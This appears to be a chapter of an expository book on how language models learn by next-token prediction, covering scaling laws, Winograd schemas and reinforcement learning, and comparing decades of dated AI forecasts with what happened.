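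The parameters start out random. During training, the model processes real text, and at each position the training program checks the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss at that position is −log p. This is the surprisal of the token, though engineers usually use natural logarithms and so measure it in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. The program then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts all of them to reduce it:

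new θ = old θ − η × (∂loss / ∂θ)

Here θ is a parameter and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Surprising tokens cause larger corrections. The model gives every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities, and the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p. The correction is therefore much larger when the model gave the correct token a probability of 1% than when it gave it 99%.

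Take the sentence "Ice left in the sun melts", and suppose that each word is one token. Two models might give these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Token | Model A | Loss in bits | Model B | Loss in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ice | 1/4096 | 12 | 1/4096 | 12 |
| left | 1/256 | 8 | 1/256 | 8 |
| in | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| sun | 1/16 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 |
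| melts | 1/16 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole sentence | | 31 | | 28 |

Model A gives "melts" a modest probability, as one of many verbs that could fit. Model B gives it a high probability, and its average loss is 4.7 bits per token instead of 5.2. Model B could have achieved this by associating "ice" with "melts", but then it would also give "melts" a high probability after "Ice left in the freezer", and its loss there would be high. Over a great deal of text about freezers, ovens and winters, a model can predict such words well only if its parameters somehow reflect what temperature does to ice.

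This creates pressure for training to produce knowledge of the world, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The adjustments might stop at shallow associations like the one between ice and melting, and until recently most specialists had good reason to expect that.

### How predictable English is

People had known for decades that good prediction requires knowledge. In 1951, Shannon measured how well people can predict text in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He asked someone to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and supplied the right letter after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly (69%) and made most of the mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, the person kept guessing each symbol until it was right, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102 symbols.

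If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits of information. Shannon calculated that the frequencies of single letters reduce this to 4.1 bits, those of pairs to about 3.6, and those of triples to 3.3. From the guessing experiments, he estimated that for a reader who knows the preceding hundred letters, the next one carries about one bit. Counts of neighbouring letters therefore explained less than half of the predictability of English.

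Counting longer sequences soon becomes hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

possible sequences of five words, and nearly all of them will be missing from any collection of text. The people who worked on prediction were therefore not especially hopeful about it. Teahan and Cleary (1996) got a text-compression program down to 1.46 bits per character. They were pessimistic about dramatic improvements in purely character-based models, because people use meaning and context that computer models of the time had "no hope of accessing". Bar-Hillel's toy box suggests a further reason for doubt, since people seldom bother to write down what every reader already knows.

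### Chomsky's two sentences

The American linguist Noam Chomsky made a more fundamental objection in 1957. He compared two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

English speakers recognize "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical but meaningless, and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" as ungrammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of it, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would rule out both for the same reason, and so could not account for grammar.

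Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that this holds only if the model gives zero probability to everything absent from its training data. Statisticians already had ways to avoid that. Turing and Good, who both also made forecasts about thinking machines, had devised one, published in 1953.

Pereira then tried Chomsky's example on a very simple model, which sorts words into 16 hidden classes that it works out from newspaper text. It calculates the chance that word y follows word x as

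p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) × p(c | x),

where c runs over the classes. The model doesn't need to have seen "green ideas". It only needs to have seen words like "green" before words like "ideas". For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this takes about 1.6 million probabilities instead of the 2.5 billion needed for every pair. The model found the grammatical string about 200,000 times more probable than the other, a difference of 17.6 bits.

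This refutes the argument as Chomsky stated it, but he had other arguments. A year earlier, he had proved that no machine with a fixed number of internal states can generate all the sentences of English and nothing else, because clauses can nest inside one another without limit. The proof still holds, and strictly speaking, it applies to every real computer, since none has unlimited memory. It matters less in practice, because people also lose track after a few levels of nesting.

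Chomsky was also right that probability and grammaticality are different. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, tested this with 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. When the two sentences in a pair mean nearly the same, the difference in probability a model gives them tracks the difference people perceive. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) likewise reports that every model it examined gives grammatical sentences higher probability, on average, than their ungrammatical counterparts. But probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly when the strings are unrelated, presumably because a grammatical sentence about something obscure can be much less probable than a common mistake.

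Chomsky's followers also argue that children hear too little language to learn grammar by general-purpose learning alone, and must be born with some of it. A child hears something like 100 million words before adulthood, while developers train large models on trillions, so the models' success shows that a machine can learn grammar from text, but not that a child could learn it in the same way.

### A test built to resist statistics

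In 2010 Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge. He named it after an example by Terry Winograd, who had built the blocks program SHRDLU. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, two of whom had helped to create the test, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The program has to identify whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase.

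The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "large". Each schema is a pair of sentences like this that differ in a word or two, which changes what the pronoun refers to. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A trick such as always picking the nearest noun would be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it would score 50% on average, the same as guessing.

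Levesque also ruled out schemas that a program could solve by counting which words occur together. For instance, he rejected "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The sentences also had to sound natural, and few candidates met all these conditions. Davis wrote most of the collection, at about three schemas an hour.

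The test ran as a competition only once, in 2016, with sixty other pronoun problems as a qualifying round. The best of six entries scored 58%. On the main collection of 273 sentences, scores then rose as follows:

| Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Written rules with knowledge from web searches | 57.1% |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2, with no extra training | 70.7% |
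| May 2019 | Kocijan's system, a language model with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | A language model with extra training on similar problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

People scored 92% on 143 of the sentences. The 75% that Davis remembers matches Kocijan's 74.7% on a related set.

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) replaced the pronoun with each possible answer and used a language model's probabilities to choose between the resulting sentences. They scored 63.7%, or about 174 correct answers out of 273, which someone guessing would reach less than once in 100,000 attempts. This evidence that language models could definitely beat chance came eleven months before Kocijan's score, which Davis regards as the breakthrough that showed it.

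In October 2018 the AI researcher Walid Saba still dismissed the method, replying in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* that data-driven approaches could not be serious models of the common-sense reasoning that language needs. Systems passed 90% thirteen months later.

The knowledge-based methods that Davis had been counting on failed. One reasoning program solved 84% of the sentences when people analysed them by hand and supplied the relevant facts. It solved fewer than half when another program did the analysis. The reasoning worked well enough, but nobody could get the knowledge into the program automatically, roughly as Bar-Hillel had predicted.

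Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because systems could pass it without reliable common sense. This criticism was made long before any system did well, which makes it more credible than if it had appeared only after the test was passed. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for the challenge without solving the problem of understanding.

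Some flaws are also too small to explain the scores. Other researchers found that simple word associations give away 37 of the 273 sentences. A system that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score only

(37 + 236/2) / 273 ≈ 57%.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues found a more serious problem in 2021. The language models they tested did considerably worse under stricter scoring, with controls for clues in the data and for what the models had picked up in training. Kocijan and colleagues note that the models in this study had been specially trained for the task, so it does not explain the later success of GPT-3, which had no such training.

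### The scaling law

Between 2018 and 2020 developers mostly kept the method and made everything bigger. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss falls smoothly as the parameters, the data and the computing power increase. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, published a widely used version of this scaling law in 2022:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

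L is the average loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text is even for a perfect model. The other terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little text.

For 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text needs a hundred times the computing:

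| Parameters | Training tokens | Calculations | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 16.5% |

The last column is e to the power of minus the loss. Each hundredfold increase in computing halves the distance to 1.69, so the loss keeps falling, but each equal reduction takes much more computing than the last. The constants are uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and got noticeably different ones, though the curve had the same general shape.

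A token averages about four characters of English, so a loss of 1.91 nats per token is roughly 0.7 bits per character. Shannon estimated about one bit per character for human readers, but he used different text and a smaller set of symbols, so the comparison is rough. Still, large models seem to have closed the gap that made Teahan and Cleary pessimistic.

### What language researchers thought in 2022

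Most researchers in natural language processing (NLP) did not expect bigger models to be enough. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 people who had each published at least two recent papers in the field. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about six months before ChatGPT. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques, with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to practically solve any important problem in the field.

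They also asked everyone to guess what percentage of their colleagues would agree, and the average guess was 47%. This was the survey's largest gap between what researchers believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. Researchers evidently thought scaling had much more support in their field than it did, perhaps because its supporters were louder or had more striking results.

Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of grammar or meaning. About as many thought some would require strong assumptions designed by experts, and 72% thought the field already focused too much on scale. They had seen GPT-3, so they must have known that text prediction produced fluent prose, but they doubted that it would do everything else.

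The 17% figure is easy to over-interpret. The statement covered "any important problem", so someone could reject it while expecting scaling to solve nearly all important problems. The survey also recorded agreement rather than probabilities, so we can't calculate a surprisal from it. The respondents were about 5% of those eligible, and more than half were from the United States. Even so, it is hard to claim that specialists in 2022 generally expected as much from this method as its strongest supporters did.

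### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

The main point of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is that developers can't use a formula for a model's loss to predict which particular abilities it will have. They can calculate the average loss in advance, which makes it less risky to spend heavily on a large model.

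Ganguli and colleagues' best example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing scores 25%, DeepMind's Gopher stayed below 30% up to 6 billion parameters and reached 60% at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a specific ability to predicting one day's weather, which is harder than predicting a season's. Sums make up a tiny part of text, so a model can get much better at them with almost no effect on its average loss.

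Jason Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent" in 2022, meaning that they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that one could not predict them by extending the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers keep score. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If the answer has four digits, and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, its score is q⁴. GPT-3's scores would then correspond to

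| Parameters | Whole sum right | Each digit right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just under 6 billion | under 1% | under 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Accuracy on individual digits improves much more steadily than accuracy on whole sums. This explains the shape of the curve well, but it helps forecasters only if they know beforehand which smaller skill to measure. Users also care about whole answers, since a bill with one wrong digit is still wrong. Someone could therefore accept the criticism and still be surprised when a model suddenly became useful for arithmetic.

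Predicting what a model will be able to do has remained difficult. In late 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that they could anticipate some jumps in ability by giving smaller models extra training on the task, but only for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple predictable trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

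Chance in training may explain some jumps in ability. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models of the same size from different random starting points. On some tasks, certain models acquired the skill and others didn't, with few in between. The probability of acquiring it rose gradually with model size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden leap. Developers rarely train a very large model twice, so they may be unable to tell whether a jump came from reaching a threshold in size or from chance.

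### Rewarding correct answers

Training models to predict text made them fluent, but they were still unreliable at long chains of reasoning. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI gave few details of its method but said that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and gets a reward when they succeed.

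DeepSeek published a detailed method with R1 in January 2025. The method starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or some code. Correct answers earn a reward, and training makes the steps in above-average attempts more likely and the steps in below-average attempts less likely.

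Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above average, and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. DeepSeek's procedure also divides these differences by their standard deviation, which keeps easy and hard problems on a similar scale. The training program adjusts the parameters in proportion to the scaled differences.

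No one has to show the model how to solve the problem. An early version, R1-Zero, went through this training without first studying worked examples, and its score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. During training it began to write longer solutions and sometimes went back to correct its own mistakes.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that is already right occasionally, and text prediction provides one. This may be why the combination worked only after the models had become large. The same requirement limits what reinforcement learning adds. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that the original models could often solve at least as many problems as the reinforced ones when both had many attempts at each. In their experiments, the training mostly made the models more reliable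 on problems they could already solve occasionally.

Training with rewards was a less surprising method than text prediction. Turing had proposed in 1950 to educate a machine with rewards and punishments, and programs had learned backgammon and Go in a similar way. How little else the method needed was unexpected. DeepSeek reported that it had also tried searching through possible solutions, as Go programs search through moves, and rewarding each step separately, but that neither had worked well enough.

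### People who expected text prediction to work

A few people had argued for text prediction long before it succeeded. Shannon had already shown that prediction and compression are the same task. He replaced every letter that a reader guessed correctly with a dash, and noted that the reader's identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could restore the passage from what remained. Better guesses leave fewer letters to send, so the message can be shorter.

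In 1999 the American computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence. His reasoning was that a machine which knew how probable every human conversation was could work out

P(answer | question) = P(question followed by answer) / P(question)

and choose its answers with the same probabilities as a person. It would then pass Turing's test. He also repeated Shannon's guessing game, and *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gives a bound of about 1.1 bits per character for English, a level that no language model had then reached. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered a prize of €50,000 for compressing 100 million characters of Wikipedia, on the grounds that better compression requires more intelligence.

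Mahoney's argument is valid for a perfect predictor but doesn't establish how good an imperfect one must be. A model can have a low average loss and still be bad at something important, as the addition example shows. Mahoney and Hutter succeeded in choosing the right thing to measure, but neither the test nor the prize came with a forecast that machines would soon do well at it.

Hutter's rules also favored ingenious small programs over the very large ones that produced the breakthrough. They counted the size of the program as part of the compressed file and limited its memory and running time. This is a sensible way to stop people from hiding Wikipedia inside the program, but it excludes a model with billions of parameters.

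There was also some evidence that size helped. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built translation models from counts of word sequences in up to two trillion words, and found that translations kept improving as they added text. The result was more striking because their method was very crude. Twelve years before Kocijan emailed Davis, a reader who took this result seriously could have raised their estimate of the odds that learning from text would work.

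## How dated forecasts compare with what happened

Mahoney and Hutter gave no dates, so nobody can work out how much the later progress should have surprised them. Many other people gave dates or probabilities, and by October 2026 enough of these forecasts had come due to compare with events. Forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s were usually too early, often by decades, while forecasts about language and reasoning since 2015 have usually been too late. Both errors look smaller when measured in bits of surprise than in years.

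### Surveys since 1972

In the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence by 1992, and another 32% expected them by 2022. If those 32% spread their dates evenly across the thirty years, the median was

1992 + 30 × (50 − 27) / 32 ≈ 2014.

Hardly anyone thought at the end of 2022 that computers had reached this level, so the 42% who expected a longer wait were right. If we treat that share as a probability, which it isn't really, the delay carried only 1.3 bits of surprisal. Even so, the respondents as a group were much more cautious than the famous quotations of the period suggest. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

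AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the main series since then. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports its first survey. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. The main question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

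| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of machines that do every task better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The 2022 number comes from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 round until September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses for that round and had a response rate of 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names.

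A forecaster who expects to be persuaded next year that machines are closer should already think so today. A good forecast therefore shouldn't drift steadily in one direction, and a sudden jump is a sign of surprise. The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-2 and GPT-3 both appeared in that period. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) put the wait at 37 years, down from 45 in 2016, a drop only slightly larger than the six years that had passed. Over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the date moved 13 years.

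This is good evidence that fluent models surprised specialists as a group. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers from the original two held much the same opinions as the rest. Oddly, forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year.

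The dates also depend on how the questions are worded. In 2023, half of the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance within 34 years. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better than humans by 2042 but did not expect full automation of every occupation until 2098. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that choosing a curve and a way to average the answers both require judgement. An error of five or ten years may therefore result as much from the questionnaire as from the researchers' views.

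### Translations, essays, songs and theorems

The 2016 survey also included questions about 32 narrower milestones, each put to at least 24 people. Several of these milestones concern language or originality, and they are much easier to check than whether machines outperform people at everything.

Researchers expected that by 2024 AI would translate most types of text, in most popular languages, about as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual person. Microsoft claimed in March 2018 that its Chinese-to-English news translations were already as good as professional ones. Later that year, Samuel Läubli and colleagues objected that judges preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents rather than single sentences. By 2023 language models were translating whole documents well between widely spoken languages. The forecast was one to six years too late, depending on whether the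 2018 or the 2023 systems count as the first to meet it.

The essay milestone was a high-school history essay that would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. These detectors look for copied passages, so the essay doesn't have to evade software that detects machine-written prose. The researchers expected the milestone in 2026, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write such an essay by early 2023. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked a few researchers about the same milestone. Four of them answered one version of the question, and their median forecast was 25 years, or 2044, about twenty years later than it happened. They were specialists, but four people are too few to represent a field.

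The survey forecast that in 2027 AI would be able to produce a song good enough for the American Top 40, and one that experienced listeners could not tell from a particular artist's new work. In 2025 the streaming company Deezer and the pollster Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people, and 97% failed to tell the AI-made music from the human-made. That is close to the second milestone, but the listeners were ordinary people and were not comparing the tracks with one artist's style. The researchers expected AI to be able to write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list in 2049. No book written entirely by a machine is known to have reached the list, though a book could be good enough and still not sell.

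The largest clear error was about the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. Researchers expected a machine to match the best entrants in 2050. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the result is weaker evidence than one from a live exam, but it fits the wider evidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes a finding from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that leading models meet or exceed human performance in competition mathematics.

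An error of 25 years need not mean great surprise. On the question about every task, the same researchers gave 10% to the first nine years and 50% to the first 45. If their probabilities for the Putnam were spread in the same proportions, they gave roughly 15% to success within nine and a half years, and

−log₂(0.15) ≈ 2.7 bits.

They also expected machines to come up with and prove theorems publishable in top journals by 2060. By 2023 researchers had moved that date to 2045, and expected a machine to solve a famous open problem by 2050. AI developers claimed both kinds of result in 2026, and mathematicians dispute how much they establish.

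### Benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the prediction company Hypermind, which offered prizes for accuracy. Two questions concerned MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. At the time, the best model solved 6.9% of MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% just before the first deadline, close to the score they had expected for June 2025. On MMLU they expected 57% by June 2022, and the best score was about 67%.

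These forecasters had money at stake and knew the current scores, so ignorance of the field doesn't explain their error well. They seem to have extrapolated from recent progress. Minerva's developers took a large language model, trained it further on scientific and mathematical text, and had it write out its steps. Earlier scores gave little reason to expect that combination.

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, collected probabilities in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Among the participants were specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the best scores by June 2025 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. They also estimated when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading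 contest for school students. In 2025 the institute published the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Specialists | Surprisal | Superforecasters | Surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 bits | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

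Adding up a column would exaggerate the surprise, because the outcomes aren't independent. Anyone who knew in 2022 how good language models would become would have raised all four probabilities. The specialists did better than the superforecasters on every question, though both groups were wrong in the same direction. The reading test surprised them least and the olympiad most, which suggests that by 2022 forecasters were used to machines that handle text but not to ones that reason through hard problems.

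The median superforecaster had expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist had expected it in 2030. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Olympiad officials marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

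Two people who had long argued about the speed of AI progress also publicly estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the olympiad by the end of 2025. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put it at about 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expected more sudden progress, put it at least at 16%. Measured by these estimates, the gold result was a surprise of 3.6 bits for Christiano and at most 2.6 bits for Yudkowsky. The difference of about one bit is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of progress, given how large their disagreement was.

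By the summer of 2025 the result was less surprising, because DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points at the 2024 olympiad, one short of gold. People had translated those problems into a formal language, and the systems had spent up to three days on some of them. In 2025 the systems read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the time limit for human contestants.

### Forecasts since 2025

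Forecasters who had watched all this did better over a single year. A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions of benchmark scores, company revenues and public concern for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how prominent a public concern AI would become. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey was designed around the idea that AI would speed up AI research, so it probably attracted people who already took fast progress seriously. The respondents' median date for machines becoming better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

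Most experts expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when "rapid" AI progress might arrive and how AI would affect people's ability to think creatively, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, the experts thought that generative AI might assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. Portfolio also reports that the heads of leading AI laboratories expected a good deal more progress than the experts. The same event could therefore surprise the public and still fall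 short of what the laboratory heads expected.

Some of the panel's numbers can't be turned into surprisals. One question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030. The result was worded as though the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by then. But a forecaster could answer 23% while being certain that most panellists would choose something else. *Introducing LEAP* records a reader's thanks after the institute corrected the wording.

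### Bets and scorecards

Kurzweil and Kapor made their bet in 2002, each staking $10,000 for charity. Kapor wins if no machine has passed a Turing test by the end of 2029. Three judges each hold a two-hour typed conversation with the machine and with each of three human rivals, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

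Kurzweil's bet, which runs until 2029 and involves two-hour interviews, sets a much harder test than the one Turing predicted machines would pass. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists in San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which judges spoke with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular personality. They therefore identified the machine correctly in only 27% of those tests, far below Turing's limit of 70%. Five minutes is little time to catch contradictions or lapses of memory, so this result doesn't settle Kurzweil's bet.

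The economist Bryan Caplan made an even-odds bet in January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on his labour economics midterm. He bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan, who was known for winning his public bets, wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. One A doesn't meet the terms, but it brought Caplan close to losing, and he had plainly misjudged how soon a machine would write good answers to his questions.

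Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to grade them every year until 2050. He predicted that a conversational agent that kept track of long-term context and did not easily fall into repetitive patterns would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2023 and as an affordable product no earlier than 2025. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, but it could lose track of a long conversation and had no access to previous ones. Depending on whether ChatGPT counts as such an agent, Brooks's laboratory date was either right or wrong by a month, and either way he was far closer than most people.

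Brooks also predicted that a "next big thing" after deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later counted language models as fulfilling this prediction, though they are a kind of deep learning. He was right about the date but mostly wrong about the method, since he had expected researchers to move in a different direction.

### The forecasts side by side

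Where a forecaster gave a range, the table shows its central date. "Too early" means the event happened later than predicted or had not clearly happened by October 2026.

| Who | Stated | Event | Forecast | Outcome | Error in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing | 1950 | Judges identify a machine at most 70% of the time | About 2000 | 2025; a claim from 2014 is disputed | 25 too early |
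| Dostert | 1954 | Translation in important areas | By 1959 | Disputed: 1964 to 2016 | 5 to 57 too early |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Music that critics value | By 1967 | Disputed: about 1997 | 30 too early |
| RAND automation panel | 1964 | Over 150 on an IQ test in English | 1990 | Disputed: 2023 | 33 too early |
| Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation, about 1997 | Disputed | 29 or more too early |
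| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | No agreed case | 32 or more too early |
| 67 computer scientists | 1972 | Adult human intelligence | About 2014 | Disputed | 12 or more too early |
| Kurzweil | 2002 | Two-hour Turing test | By 2029 | Open | – |
| Davis | 2010 | Computer wins *Jeopardy!* | Not before 2020 | 2011 | At least 9 too late |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Amateur-level translation | 2024 | Disputed: 2018 to 2023 | 1 to 6 too late |
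| AI researchers | 2016 | High-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 3 too late |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Song like a given artist's | 2027 | Disputed: 2025 | 2 too late |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Bestselling novel | 2049 | Open | – |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 | 25 too late |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Publishable theorems | 2060 | Disputed claims in 2026 | Up to 34 too late |
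| Brooks | 2018 | Conversational agent in a laboratory | Not before 2023 | Disputed: late 2022 | 0 |
| Musk | 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | By 2025 | No agreed case | 1 or more too early |
| Hypermind forecasters | 2021 | About half of MATH solved | 2025 | 2022 | 3 too late |
| Tournament specialists | 2022 | Olympiad gold | 2030 | 2025 | 5 too late |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Olympiad gold | 2035 | 2025 | 10 too late |
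| Caplan | 2023 | As on five of six examinations | Not before 2029 | One A in 2023; disputed | Up to 6 too late |

Whether and when some forecasts came true depends on how generously one reads them. Dostert's forecast could count as fulfilled by 1964, when nuclear scientists were reading rough machine translations, in 1977, when the Canadian weather service began using machine translation for its bulletins, or in 2016, when Google switched to neural networks for translation. In 1997 an audience in Oregon took music by David Cope's composing program for real Bach, but the listeners were not critics, and it is unclear whether imitation Bach is what Simon and Newell meant.

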